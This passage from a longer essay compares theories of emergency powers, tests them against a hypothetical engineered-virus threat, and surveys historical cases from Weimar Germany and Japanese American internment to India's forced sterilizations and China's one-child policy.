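Three days can be enough time to legislate. In May 1940 the British Parliament took one day to pass an act that gave ministers control over everybody's property and labor. If a legislature can meet, it can grant the missing power. The case is hard only if legislators can't meet in time, or if ministers fear that telling several hundred of them would warn the plotter.

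### Power granted by somebody else

In an emergency, the Roman Republic could appoint a dictator, an office Ackerman (2004) describes in *The Emergency Constitution*. The Senate proposed a dictatorship, and one or both of the consuls, the republic's two chief executives, made the appointment, though no consul could appoint himself. The dictator had a particular task, such as repelling an invasion, and held the power of life and death while he carried it out. But he depended on the Senate for money, could not start an offensive war, and had to leave office within six months. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators in three hundred years, none of whom stayed past the limit.

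Julius Caesar later became dictator for life, which gave the office its bad name. In his *Discourses on Livy*, written around 1517, Niccolò Machiavelli argued that the office was not to blame, because Caesar had an army and would have ruled under some other title without it. The original office did no harm because its holder served briefly, for a stated purpose, and couldn't change the constitution. Machiavelli thought that a republic without such an office would have to obey its laws and perish in a crisis, or break them for a good reason and so make it easier for someone to break them for a bad reason later.

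In the test case, a consul could name a dictator overnight, and soldiers could enter the laboratories by morning. The Roman system relied on consuls being reluctant to name a dictator, because doing so meant handing over their own power. A modern country can adopt the Roman rule against self-appointment without replacing its leader. For instance, a prime minister who wanted emergency powers might have to get them from a panel chosen by the opposition. This would address Ackerman's objection that modern countries choose seasoned politicians to lead them, and that it would be odd to replace a Winston Churchill just when the country needed him.

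The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter drew general lessons from Rome and from modern Germany, France, Britain and the United States. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) he set out eleven conditions for emergency rule, which come down to these:

- The government needs the powers to save the constitutional order.
- The people who will hold the powers decide neither when they begin nor when they end.
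- The government arranges for the powers to end before it starts to use them.
- Officials act under legal authority, represent everyone who wants to defend the constitution, and remain answerable for what they do.
- No measure is permanent or goes further than the crisis requires.
- Afterward, the country returns as fully as possible to its earlier arrangements.

Under Rossiter's conditions the ministers could not search the laboratories, because no law authorizes them to. He was less strict when he judged actual leaders. He admired Abraham Lincoln, who suspended habeas corpus at the start of the Civil War without first asking Congress. His conditions are more useful to people drafting an emergency law than to ministers who don't have one.

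Critics can also object that nobody is responsible for enforcing Rossiter's conditions, so a leader can keep his powers just by insisting that the crisis isn't over. Rossiter's defenders would answer that a legislature can write the conditions into law, and Ackerman's proposal is an attempt to do so.

### Ackerman's escalator

Ackerman would let the executive declare an emergency alone, but only for long enough for the legislature to consider it. The legislature could then extend the emergency for a few months at a time, by increasingly large majorities. He calls this requirement a "supermajoritarian escalator".

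| Stage | Length | Support needed | Members of a 100-seat chamber who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration by the executive | 1 week, or 2 if the legislature is not in session | None | – |
| First extension | 2 or 3 months | Simple majority | 50 |
| Second extension | 2 months | 60% | 41 |
| Third extension | 2 months | 70% | 31 |
| Every later extension | 2 months | 80% | 21 |

Ackerman intends the rising majorities to change how politicians behave from the start. Legislators who care about civil liberties can vote for the emergency at first, to show that they take the threat seriously, and withdraw their support later. The executive knows that it will soon need the opposition's votes, which gives it a reason to use its powers mildly but also to hide its mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate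 access to every document.

Most existing sunset clauses are weaker. Israel's legislature can renew an emergency every year by a simple majority, and when Ackerman wrote, the country had been in one continuously since its creation. Poland's constitution is too strict. It allows ninety days and one extension of sixty, after which the emergency must end even if the crisis continues. Ackerman thinks this encourages officials to break the law.

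South Africa's constitution comes closest to his idea. It requires a 60 percent vote for each three-month extension after the first. But a dominant party can reach 60 percent by itself, and the African National Congress then held 266 of the 400 seats.

The American rules favor the president. Under the National Emergencies Act, he can renew an emergency himself each year and veto a congressional resolution to end it. He needs 34 of the 100 senators to sustain the veto. Under Ackerman's escalator, 21 senators could eventually end the emergency over his objection.

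Ackerman offers some evidence that there would be enough dissenters. In the Congress that passed the USA PATRIOT Act after the September 11 attacks, 115 of the 435 members of the House of Representatives sided with the American Civil Liberties Union on at least 80 percent of fifteen issues. That is 26 percent of the House, enough to defeat an extension that needed 80 percent. But voting that way over two years is easier than voting to release suspects a few months after an attack.

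A small minority could also abuse its veto, perhaps by demanding an unrelated favor for its votes while the danger was still real. This risk is tolerable with terrorism because the ordinary criminal law remains in force, and after six months the police should have found evidence against most of the detainees who are dangerous. Ackerman also wants full financial compensation for innocent detainees, which would make long detentions more expensive.

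None of this helps the ministers with the virus, because Ackerman would "insist on an actual attack" before anyone could declare an emergency. He argues that security services always portray threats as serious and that their reports are secret, so a leader could nearly always claim a "clear and present danger". The worry is reasonable. If a security service gave one such warning a year and one in twenty was correct, a government that acted on all of them would detain about 12,000 people over twenty years to stop one plotter. That might be acceptable if each detention lasted three days, but much harder to defend if each lasted six months.

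Ackerman designed the escalator for attacks that a state survives. It is meant to reassure a frightened public and prevent a second attack, but waiting until after the first event would be too late for a worldwide pandemic. He recognizes that different dangers need different rules, and he praises Canada's Emergencies Act, which requires renewal every 30 days for a terrorist threat and every 120 days for a war. He allows that unlimited emergency powers may be plausible when the threat is existential.

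Ministers don't need unlimited powers to respond to a warning. A law could let them act for 72 hours if a few opposition members, from a body like Ackerman's oversight committees, read the evidence the night the warning came and agreed. Legislators would have to pass that law beforehand.

Tribe and Gudridge (2004) distrust Ackerman's whole project. In their reply to him, *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, they object to what they describe as talk at the time of "leaving the Constitution behind". Ackerman himself concedes that officials who have elaborate emergency machinery may start using it for moderate crises. He thinks the risk is worth taking because he expects large attacks to happen too often for judges to repair the damage between them. More than two decades later, the United States has not suffered another attack on the scale of September 11, which weakens his argument.

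### Breaking the law and answering for it

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that the executive needs prerogative, a power to act for the public good without legal authority and sometimes against the law. He thought this power necessary because legislatures are slow and nobody can foresee everything a law should cover. In his example, an official may pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading.

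Locke would let the ministers search the laboratories if they were honestly trying to protect the public. His theory relies on trust. If rulers betray it and there is no one to appeal to, the people's last resort is to resist them. But Locke himself observed that the reigns of good princes had been the most dangerous to liberty, because bad successors claimed the powers that people had gladly let the good ones use. He answered that the people could take back any power that no longer served them, though they might have to fight for it.

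The legal scholar Oren Gross proposed in 2003 that officials who face a grave enough danger should break the law openly. Ministers who ordered illegal searches of scientists, for example, would publicly admit that they had no legal power to do so and wait for the public's verdict. The legislature might ratify the searches by passing an act that protects the ministers from lawsuits, or prosecutors might charge them and the state might have to pay the scientists damages. Because the ministers can't know which will happen, Gross expects them to break the law only when they believe they must. The law itself stays the same, so the next government can't treat the searches as a legal precedent.

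Thomas Jefferson had taken a similar view in 1810, when he wrote that a good officer would act at his own risk and trust his country to judge him justly.

Ackerman objects that lawlessness may escalate once officials treat it as a virtue. They might stoke public fear and use it to build a permanent regime of arbitrary rule. Gross's supporters can reply that officials will break the law in a great enough crisis whatever scholars recommend, and that it is better if they have to admit it. This reply is persuasive for a single act like the searches, which would be over in three days. The ministers would still need money from the legislature and obedience from the police.

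The public's judgment is less reliable than Gross needs it to be. Voters will forgive almost anything if the police find the virus. If the police find nothing, the source may have been wrong, or the searches may have scared the plotter away, which is the difficulty Slate raised about disasters that never happen. The evidence is secret, so voters might never learn which is true. The risk of punishment also deters some ministers much more than others, because a popular leader can expect ratification even for a foolish search. Finally, millions of voters who did not spend three days in custody themselves may find it easy to excuse what happened to 600 scientists, especially if many of the scientists are foreigners.

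### Whether any law can bind the decision

Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who later joined the Nazi Party, took the more radical view that someone must stand above the law and decide when it applies, because no rule can list in advance every danger that might require breaking the rules. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," he wrote in *Political Theology* (1922). A year earlier, his *Dictatorship* had distinguished a commissarial dictator, like the Roman kind, who suspends the constitution temporarily to save it, from a sovereign dictator, who sets it aside to create a new one.

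On Schmitt's account, whoever could order the searches in the test case and make the police obey would be sovereign, and could do whatever seemed necessary. Schmitt offers no standard for judging whether the ministers had gone too far.

Schmitt is right that nobody can write a complete list of emergencies. But a constitution can specify who can declare an emergency and how long it lasts without defining what one is, as the Roman constitution did. Schmitt would reply that in the worst crises somebody has to decide whether to follow even those procedures. That is true, but one person rarely makes that decision alone. The police must decide whether to carry out the leader's orders, the treasury whether to pay for them, and judges whether to release anyone detained. If enough of these people refuse, the leader cannot suspend the procedures.

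The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben adopted much of Schmitt's description but regarded the sovereign as a menace. In *State of Exception*, published in English in 2005, he argued that emergency rule has become a normal technique of government. *Legalizing Lawlessness* (2006) quotes the book's description of the exception as "neither internal nor external to the juridical order". Governments use legal forms to take away the protection of the law, and if they can do this to anyone, nobody's rights are secure.

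Agamben's theory relies on a reading of Western legal history in which emergency powers spread. It gives a reason to expect that guards would still be at the forty laboratories long after the 72 hours had passed, but it doesn't tell the ministers what to do about the virus.

Agamben's critics point out that the law still applies when a government breaks it. In 2004 the US Supreme Court ruled that prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, the usual example of a place beyond the law, could challenge their detention. Calling their treatment a crime also assumes that the law still applied. Agamben's defenders can answer that the prisoners waited years for any benefit, and that a right enforced years late protects people poorly. That objection is fair, but it is a reason to make courts faster, not evidence that law is an illusion.

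The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule also borrow from Schmitt, but they think the result is mostly benign. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argued that judges and legislators should defer to the executive in an emergency because it has the best information and can act fastest. Judges who try to correct it, they argued, are likely to make things worse. Fear doesn't change this, in their view, because judges are as likely to panic as presidents.

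Vermeule added in *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009) that American law inevitably contains legal "black holes" and "grey holes". *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law*, a response to him, distinguishes the two. Black holes are exceptions that free officials from all legal constraints. Grey holes appear when judges keep a legal test such as "reasonableness" or "good cause" but apply it so gently in a crisis that it hardly restrains officials. A judge in the test case might create a grey hole by ruling that holding 600 people was reasonable under an old public-health statute that permits "reasonable" precautions against disease.

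Posner and Vermeule would therefore let the ministers act with little or no interference from the courts. They rely on politics to prevent abuse, since a leader who misuses emergency powers loses public support. But the public can't punish misuse it doesn't know about, and here the evidence is secret. They answer this kind of objection in *The Executive Unbound* (2011), suggesting that a president can earn the public's trust by appointing political opponents or sharing information with them. Some presidents would do this, but those most likely to abuse the power have the least reason to.

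The need for speed justifies less judicial deference than Posner and Vermeule suppose, at least in this case. It is a good reason to let the ministers go ahead with the searches before a full hearing, but not for a judge to defer to them a month later, when the danger has passed and there is time to read the file.

### Keeping the emergency within the law

*Legal Holes* (2015) traces the dispute over such gaps to the 1920s and 1930s, when Schmitt's main opponent was the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who wanted a legal system without any. Vermeule's opponent in the modern version is David Dyzenhaus, who distinguishes the rule of law from mere rule by law in *The Constitution of Law*. Officials rule by law if a statute authorizes what they do. The rule of law also requires them to respect principles such as fairness and individual liberty, which Dyzenhaus thinks judges, legislators and ministers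 can all uphold in an emergency.

On Dyzenhaus's view, the ministers could still put a short bill to a secret session of the legislature, like those sometimes held in Britain during the world wars, and a judge could examine the evidence behind closed doors. If the legislature couldn't meet, the ministers might be able to rely on the common law defense of necessity. English judges accepted early in the seventeenth century that people may pull down a house to stop a fire, decades before Locke used the example. The defense would more easily cover breaking down a laboratory door than detaining 600 people, so a government that insisted on legality might have to search the buildings and let the staff go home.

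Dyzenhaus relies heavily on judges, though he admits that their record in emergencies is "at worst dismal, at best ambiguous". In 1941 Britain's highest court ruled in *Liversidge v. Anderson* that a minister's own belief was enough to justify detaining someone, although the regulation required "reasonable cause". South African judges later followed the same reasoning under apartheid. In 1964 they refused to let a detainee, Albie Sachs, have reading or writing materials, because his detention was meant to pressure him into talking. Dyzenhaus thinks that judges who present such rulings as the rule of law make matters worse, since they make the government's actions seem lawful without restraining them.

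He responds to the dismal record by noting that some judges did better with the same materials. Lord Atkin dissented in *Liversidge*, and two lower-court judges had ruled that Sachs should have his books. These examples show that judges can resist, but not that they usually will, so a country would be unwise to make them its only safeguard.

In *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009), the Canadian political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar argues that emergencies do not suspend ordinary norms and that rights always have to compete with other moral claims. For example, a food inspector enters a restaurant kitchen without suspecting its owner of anything, and nobody thinks the owner has lost the right to privacy. An emergency gives more weight to saving lives, but the same rights still count, and officials still have to answer to courts, journalists and voters.

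Lazar could accept the searches if the ministers gave honest reasons and did no more harm than necessary. Her theory relies on citizens to hold them to this. For example, when the nurse Kaci Hickox returned to the United States in 2014 after treating Ebola patients in West Africa, officials tried to quarantine her without good scientific grounds. She went to court and won while the public was still frightened.

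One difficulty is that almost any right will be outweighed when billions of lives are at stake. Lazar can reply that a right still affects how officials behave even when it is outweighed. Suppose the laboratories are the same size and the police can clear a third of the laboratories each day. If they release the staff of each laboratory as soon as they have cleared it, the 600 people spend a total of about 1,200 days in custody, instead of the 1,800 they would spend if everyone were held until the last laboratory was cleared. Officials who thought the staff's rights had been suspended would have no reason to release anyone early. But weighing rights against lives takes judgment, and frightened people judge badly, so it works best alongside a firm time limit.

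In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), the American literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues that the best emergency responses are fast because people thought about them beforehand. She therefore rejects the assumption that people have to stop deliberating when they need to act quickly. Someone trained in cardiopulmonary resuscitation acts without stopping to debate, but doctors worked out the procedure carefully, and the rescuer chose to learn it. Her larger example is Switzerland, which built shelters for its population against nuclear war under laws that its citizens had a chance to debate.

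Scarry would let the ministers carry out any plan the public had already approved. Here there isn't one, so she would blame the government for not making one. That criticism is fair but of no use during the 72 hours. Nobody can plan for every danger, but a plan doesn't need to predict the danger exactly. Resuscitation works in much the same way whatever stopped the heart, and a rule about who may authorize an urgent search would work for a virus, a bomb or a danger nobody has thought of.

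### If the danger lasts thirty years

Now suppose the instructions for making the virus have leaked. Any of several thousand laboratories could produce it, and scientists expect to need thirty years to develop a reliable defense. There is no particular attack to stop and no date when the danger will pass.

The Roman dictatorship would be the first model to fail in a thirty-year emergency, which would require sixty dictators in succession, each serving six months. Appointing a dictator would become routine, so the consuls' reluctance to do it would no longer protect anybody. Schmitt's commissarial dictator would fare no better, because after thirty years nobody under 48 would have voted under the constitution he was supposed to restore. Rossiter's conditions forbid permanent measures, so they would rule out the arrangement altogether. Even in 1948, he suspected that crisis institutions might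 become lasting features of peacetime government.

Keeping an emergency in force for thirty years under Ackerman's escalator would require about 180 votes, nearly all of them needing 80 percent support. Even if each vote had a 99 percent chance of success, the emergency would have only about a 16 percent chance of lasting that long. If 80 percent of legislators did keep supporting it, they could instead pass an ordinary statute, and in many countries they would have more than enough votes in the legislature for a constitutional amendment. Ackerman wrote that his proposals make most sense for occasional attacks, and that no legal structure could save civil liberties if attacks became too frequent.

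Gross's model fails because it relies on the public ratifying the government's conduct after the emergency, and the emergency never ends. If the public waited until the danger was over, the first detainees would be thirty years older and many of the ministers would be dead. If it ratified the government's conduct every year, officials would soon take next year's approval for granted, and the country would in effect have a new law that nobody had properly drafted. Locke's prerogative would become custom in the same way, as six or seven successive governments inherited whatever the first had done.

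Posner and Vermeule's approach sets no time limit on deference to the executive, but it loses most of its justification in an emergency that lasts decades. Although judges and legislators have less information than the executive in the first three days, they don't need to remain uninformed for thirty years. If they kept deferring anyway, Agamben's description of the exception that becomes the norm would fit the country quite well.

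The approaches of Dyzenhaus, Lazar and Scarry suit a long emergency best, because none of them depends on a quick return to normal. A legislature could debate the danger at length and pass permanent rules for laboratories, and courts could review how officials applied them. Citizens would have to reconsider the rules from time to time, since after thirty years many of the people living under them would have been children, or not yet born, when the legislature passed them.

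Permanent law can also be dangerous. The South African statute under which the police held Sachs allowed detention for ninety days at a time, and the government had to renew the statute every year, but later statutes allowed indefinite detention. "The Permanence of the Temporary", a 1966 article, had criticized the country's detention laws.

A sunset clause can still help with a long-lasting danger if it applies to each use of a power instead of to the law that creates the power. The legislature could pass a permanent statute that lets ministers search laboratories without the usual grounds for suspicion, but only after a panel they didn't choose has seen the evidence and approved an order. The statute could last for thirty years, but each order would expire after 72 hours, and the panel would need new evidence to approve another.

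## What governments have done with emergency powers

Governments have used emergency powers often enough to test theorists' predictions about whether leaders will use them well and give them back. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2016. At least 125 governments declared one during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*.

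### Emergencies and democratic decline

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier draft, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59 percent. They matched records of declared emergencies with a database that draws on more than 3,000 country experts and contains 54 cases of a democracy eroding substantially or breaking down. Their comparison accounted for factors such as economic development and inequality, as they explained in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019).

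If a democracy normally had a 2 percent chance per year of starting to erode, a 75 percent increase would make it 3.5 percent. Over ten years, the chance would be about 30 percent instead of 18 percent.

But this doesn't show that emergencies cause the decline, because leaders who already want more power may declare more of them. Suppose 20 of 100 democracies have such a leader and each has a 12 percent chance of eroding in a given year, while the other 80 each have a 2 percent chance, and an emergency changes neither figure. If half of the ambitious leaders declare an emergency but only a fifth of the others do, 5.8 percent of the democracies under an emergency would erode, compared with 3.4 percent of the rest. Emergencies would seem to raise the risk by about 74 percent, although they had no effect. Controlling for wealth and inequality doesn't remove this problem, because neither measures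 a leader's intentions. Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

Turkey seems to fit that description. *State of Emergency and Democratic Backsliding* (Tortolini, 2026) dates the decline of Turkish democracy from 2011, five years before the failed coup that led President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan to declare an emergency. The emergency let him move much faster. His government jailed more than 40,000 people and fired more than 140,000, by Good Authority's count. It also replaced the parliamentary system with a presidential one while opponents could hardly campaign, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*. The institute found that emergencies also sped up decline in Hungary and Venezuela. But it chose five countries that had already declined, so its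 study can't show how often an emergency leads to decline.

Natural disasters provide a better test, because they happen regardless of a president's ambitions. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* found no link between natural disasters and democratic decline in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018, but did find one for emergencies over man-made domestic events. This suggests that selection explains part of Lührmann and Rooney's result, though flood emergencies may also be less harmful because they tend to be short and local. An attack with an engineered virus would be a man-made event, so Peltz's finding on natural disasters would not cover it.

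Emergency powers might also help cause emergencies. *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, which examines democracies since 1816, argues that such powers give leaders an incentive to invite crises in which they can use them.

### Whether stronger powers save lives

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt tested whether emergency powers achieve their purpose. They scored constitutions on how easily a government can declare an emergency and on what it may do afterward, such as suspending rights, censoring the press or dissolving parliament. They compared these scores with deaths from natural disasters in 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, adjusting for the number of people each disaster affected. More people died where the constitution gave the executive greater powers, and the power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of the difference.

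Leaders usually inherit their constitutions, so their own ambitions are less likely to explain this result. But the pattern was the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, and powers that were never invoked are unlikely to have caused deaths. Sweeping powers may instead be more common in badly run countries. Even so, the study weakens the case that such powers save lives.

*Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) ran a similar test on the Covid-19 pandemic. It scored 144 governments on abuses such as discrimination, police violence, censorship and emergency measures with no end date, but did not count ordinary lockdowns as abuses. Only 14 countries had no recorded abuses from March to December 2020, and the abuses had no significant relationship with reported Covid-19 deaths. Governments that censor the press can also hide deaths, but the overall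 result was much the same with estimates of excess deaths, which exist for fewer countries. The study found no sign that the abuses made people safer, though it doesn't show whether lockdowns worked.

Most of the abuses also became less severe. Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021), in *Pandemic Backsliding*, counted 48 countries with minor violations or none in spring 2020, and 83 a year later. The number with major violations fell from 37 to 19. Between February 2020 and February 2022, governments postponed 80 elections but held about twice as many on schedule, according to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*.

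Courts restrained some governments. When Lesotho's prime minister shut down parliament, the High Court ruled that he had acted illegally, and parliament resumed its sessions. But in El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele defied three rulings against arbitrary detention and later orchestrated a purge of the judges. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a research review, reports that countries with a stronger rule of law had a lower risk of democratic decline during the pandemic.

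### Weimar Germany: from habit to capture

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president take any measures necessary to restore public order, including suspending seven basic rights. The Reichstag, the elected chamber of parliament, could cancel any of them by majority vote. Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used the article 136 times, against armed uprisings and later against hyperinflation. The republic survived these crises, and politicians became used to governing by decree.

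In July 1930 Chancellor Heinrich Brüning used Article 48 to enact a budget that the Reichstag had rejected. When the Reichstag canceled the decree, President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued a new decree. In the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats then tolerated Brüning's decrees, partly because they feared the result of another election. The Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930 but only 5 in 1932, while the number of emergency decrees rose from 5 to at least 60.

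Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. The day after an arsonist burned the Reichstag building in February, President Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree, which suspended seven constitutional rights "until further notice". By the end of April, the police had jailed about 25,000 people in Prussia alone. The Enabling Act, passed in March, let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The act was due to expire after four years, but by 1937 the Reichstag contained no opposition and renewed it.

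Article 48 let Hitler begin his dictatorship with a legal power that his opponents had already accepted when others used it. This is the danger of the turnkey system that Bostrom describes, and it arose even though Weimar's parliament formally had a veto. German democracy might have fallen even without Article 48, because in July 1932 the Nazis and the Communists, who both wanted to end the republic, together won more than half the seats.

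### The internment of Japanese Americans

In February 1942, ten weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt authorized the army to exclude anyone it chose from military zones. The army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, two-thirds of them American citizens, and the government held most of them in camps. General John DeWitt, who commanded the region, said the removal was a military necessity. He called the fact that no sabotage had yet occurred "a disturbing and confirming indication" that it would.

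DeWitt claimed that people on shore were signaling to enemy ships, but the FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had investigated and found no such signals. Justice Department lawyers wanted to warn the Supreme Court in a footnote, but their superiors weakened it until it revealed almost nothing. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the justices upheld the removal by six votes to three, relying heavily on the army's judgment. Posner and Vermeule want judges to defer to the executive because it has the best information, but in this case the executive withheld that information from the Court.

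In Hawaii, much closer to the fighting, the authorities interned fewer than 2,000 of about 150,000 people of Japanese descent, and nobody there committed sabotage either. The comparison with the mainland isn't perfect, because all of Hawaii was under martial law, but it makes the claim that mainland internment was necessary very hard to believe.

On the day of the *Korematsu* ruling, the court also decided that the government could not keep holding a citizen it admitted was loyal. The army had announced the day before that most detainees could go home. A judge threw out Fred Korematsu's conviction in 1983 because the government had withheld evidence, and in 1988 Congress apologized and granted each survivor $20,000.

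### France: temporary powers in permanent law

After terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015, President François Hollande declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law. The law let police search homes without a judge's approval and let the interior minister confine people to their homes on suspicion. Police carried out more than 4,000 searches. The first 3,000 or so turned up hundreds of weapons but led to only a few terrorism investigations.

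Parliament extended the emergency six times before it ended on 1 November 2017. Two days earlier, a new law had made milder versions of its powers available in normal times. Under it, the minister could restrict a suspect to his town instead of his home, for up to a year, and searches again needed a judge's approval. Legislators set these powers to expire at the end of 2020, then postponed the date, and made them permanent in July 2021.

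French politicians could reasonably argue that terrorism had not ended with the emergency, and that a debated statute with judicial checks was better than endless renewals. But the confinement power still applies to people who have not been charged with a crime, and it would probably have been much harder to pass as a permanent law in October 2015, before the emergency.

### How the United States lost its legislative check

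POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* describes three safeguards that Congress included when it passed the act in 1976. An emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it, Congress would consider every six months whether to end it, and the two chambers could end it at any time by simple majorities, without the president's signature. The last safeguard was a legislative veto, which lets Congress cancel an executive action by its own vote.

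In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that legislative vetoes were unconstitutional. Congress then amended the emergencies law to require a joint resolution to end an emergency, which the president can veto, according to the Niskanen Center. By February 2026 presidents had declared 91 emergencies under the law, and more than half were still in force, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One of them, over Iran, dates from Jimmy Carter's presidency.

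In 2019 the change kept Congress from ending an emergency. President Trump had declared it to pay for a wall on the Mexican border after Congress refused him most of the money. Both chambers voted to end it, with 59 of the 100 senators in favor, which would have been enough under the original act. But Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override him.

Congress can also disable the checks it still has. The act's fast-track procedure lets a simple majority reach a final vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). But in March 2025 the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of its session would not count as calendar days under the act, so the deadline for a vote on Trump's new tariff emergencies could not arrive. In 2023, by contrast, Congress voted to end the Covid-19 emergency despite President Biden's opposition, as the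 Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* notes, and Biden signed the resolution.

In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug smuggling and "large and persistent" trade deficits. He then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president "regulate" imports to deal with an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. The rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act does not authorize tariffs.

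Like the judges in Strasbourg, the majority examined the measure and did not decide whether a persistent deficit can be an emergency. Three of the six relied on a doctrine that Congress must speak clearly when it delegates a power of great importance, and wrote that this applies to emergency statutes too. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the act was enough. The act still allows a president to block or prohibit many foreign transactions, and Trump used that power for his order on grid equipment six months later.

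The ruling came about a year after the first tariffs. The Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* records that Trump imposed replacements within hours under Section 122 of a 1974 trade law. Unlike the open-ended power he had used before, Section 122 limits tariffs to 15 percent and to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

The government owed importers about $166 billion in tariff refunds and had paid more than $115 billion by August, according to *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds, American importers are one* (Rogelberg, 2026). In November, lawyers for more than 330,000 importers asked a trade court to order automatic refunds for all of them. The administration wants to pay only those who sued. Many small businesses are still waiting for their money, even though the legality of the tariffs is settled.

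### Forecasts of overpopulation

None of these governments was trying to prevent a global disaster that existed only in forecasts. The closest precedent for that is population control.

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. He wanted governments to limit births "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". William and Paul Paddock had argued in *Famine 1975!* (1967) that India was beyond saving and that the United States should stop sending it food. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report for the Club of Rome, a group of businesspeople and scientists, used a computer model to predict that population and industry would collapse within a century if trends continued.

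These people had reasons for their fears. The world's population was growing by about 2 percent a year, faster than ever before, and India had needed huge shipments of American grain in 1966. Many governments and aid agencies shared those fears.

### Forced sterilization in India

In June 1975 a court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice and annulled her election to parliament, and protesters demanded that she resign. She then declared India's Emergency, which was not a response to population growth. The Emergency let her censor the press and jail about 100,000 people without trial. In April 1976 the Supreme Court ruled, by four votes to one, that detainees could not challenge their detention in court.

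Gandhi's son Sanjay, who held no government office, then made sterilization one of his main causes. The central government set targets for the states, and many states raised them. Officials passed the targets down to teachers, police officers and clerks, who could lose pay if they didn't bring in enough people. In some places a man needed a sterilization certificate to get a license, a loan or a house. Police sometimes used force. In November 1976 they surrounded Uttawar, a mainly Muslim village near Delhi, and took away hundreds of men. Doctors then sterilized many of them.

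Doctors performed about 8 million sterilizations in the year to March 1977, around three times as many as in the year before. Some patients were willing, but nobody knows how many. The poor, the lower castes and Muslims suffered most, because they depended on things that officials could withhold. A later commission of inquiry recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and more than 500 complaints that officials had sterilized unmarried people.

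The Emergency made this possible by silencing people who would normally have objected. Newspapers couldn't report the abuses, opposition leaders were in prison, and courts would not free anyone the police detained. Foreign supporters of population control didn't object much either. Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, visited in late 1976 and praised the government's determination.

Gandhi called an election for March 1977, apparently expecting to win. Her party lost nearly every seat in the northern states, where the sterilization campaign had been harshest. The Emergency ended after 21 months, and the number of sterilizations fell below a million the following year. Parliament amended the constitution in 1978 so that a government could no longer declare an emergency over an "internal disturbance" or suspend the right to life and personal liberty.

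The campaign could not have made much difference to India's population. Even if each of the 8 million operations had prevented two births, the total of 16 million would have been only a little more than one year's growth. The campaign also made people distrust family planning, so it may have delayed the decline in births it was meant to bring about.

### China's one-child policy

China's policy owed more to a particular forecast. In 1978 Song Jian, a mathematician who worked on missile guidance, visited Europe and came across work in the style of *The Limits to Growth*. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh describes in *Just One Child* (2008) how he applied the mathematics of missile control to population. His team calculated that if Chinese women continued to have three children each, the population would pass 4 billion by 2080. They thought the ideal population was about 700 million or less.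 Few social scientists could challenge the calculations, because the Cultural Revolution had destroyed their disciplines.

The projection's main assumption, that women would average three births each for a century, was already out of date and ignored a rapid decline. The average had fallen from nearly six in 1970 to fewer than three by 1978, during an earlier campaign for late marriage and small families that itself involved considerable pressure.

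In September 1980 the Chinese Communist Party published an open letter asking couples to have only one child. The policy did not suspend any law, and it later became an ordinary statute, but party leaders presented it as temporary. They suggested that a different policy would be possible in thirty years, once population pressure had eased, and the one-child policy ended after thirty-five years.

Local officials in China enforced the birth limit with heavy fines, job losses, compulsory contraceptive devices, sterilization and abortion. In 1983, the harshest year, Chinese doctors performed about 21 million sterilizations and 14 million abortions. Many women would have chosen these procedures anyway, but many others had no choice. That year the United Nations gave its first Population Award jointly to Indira Gandhi and Qian Xinzhong, the head of China's family planning commission.

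China's Communist Party relaxed its one-child rule from 1984, and in most provinces rural couples whose first child was a girl could have a second. The rule still caused lasting harm. Many parents wanted their only or last permitted child to be a boy and aborted female fetuses, and by 2004 about 121 boys were born for every 100 girls.

Chinese officials have said that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births. *Challenging Myths about China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) rejects this figure because most of the fall in fertility came before 1980, and economic development would have lowered fertility further without the policy. In Thailand, births per woman fell from an average of more than five to about two between 1970 and 1990 without a one-child rule. Chinese women now have about one child each, the population has been shrinking since 2022, and the government pays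 parents a subsidy for young children. The United Nations expects China to have fewer than 1 billion people in 2080.

### What became of the overpopulation forecast
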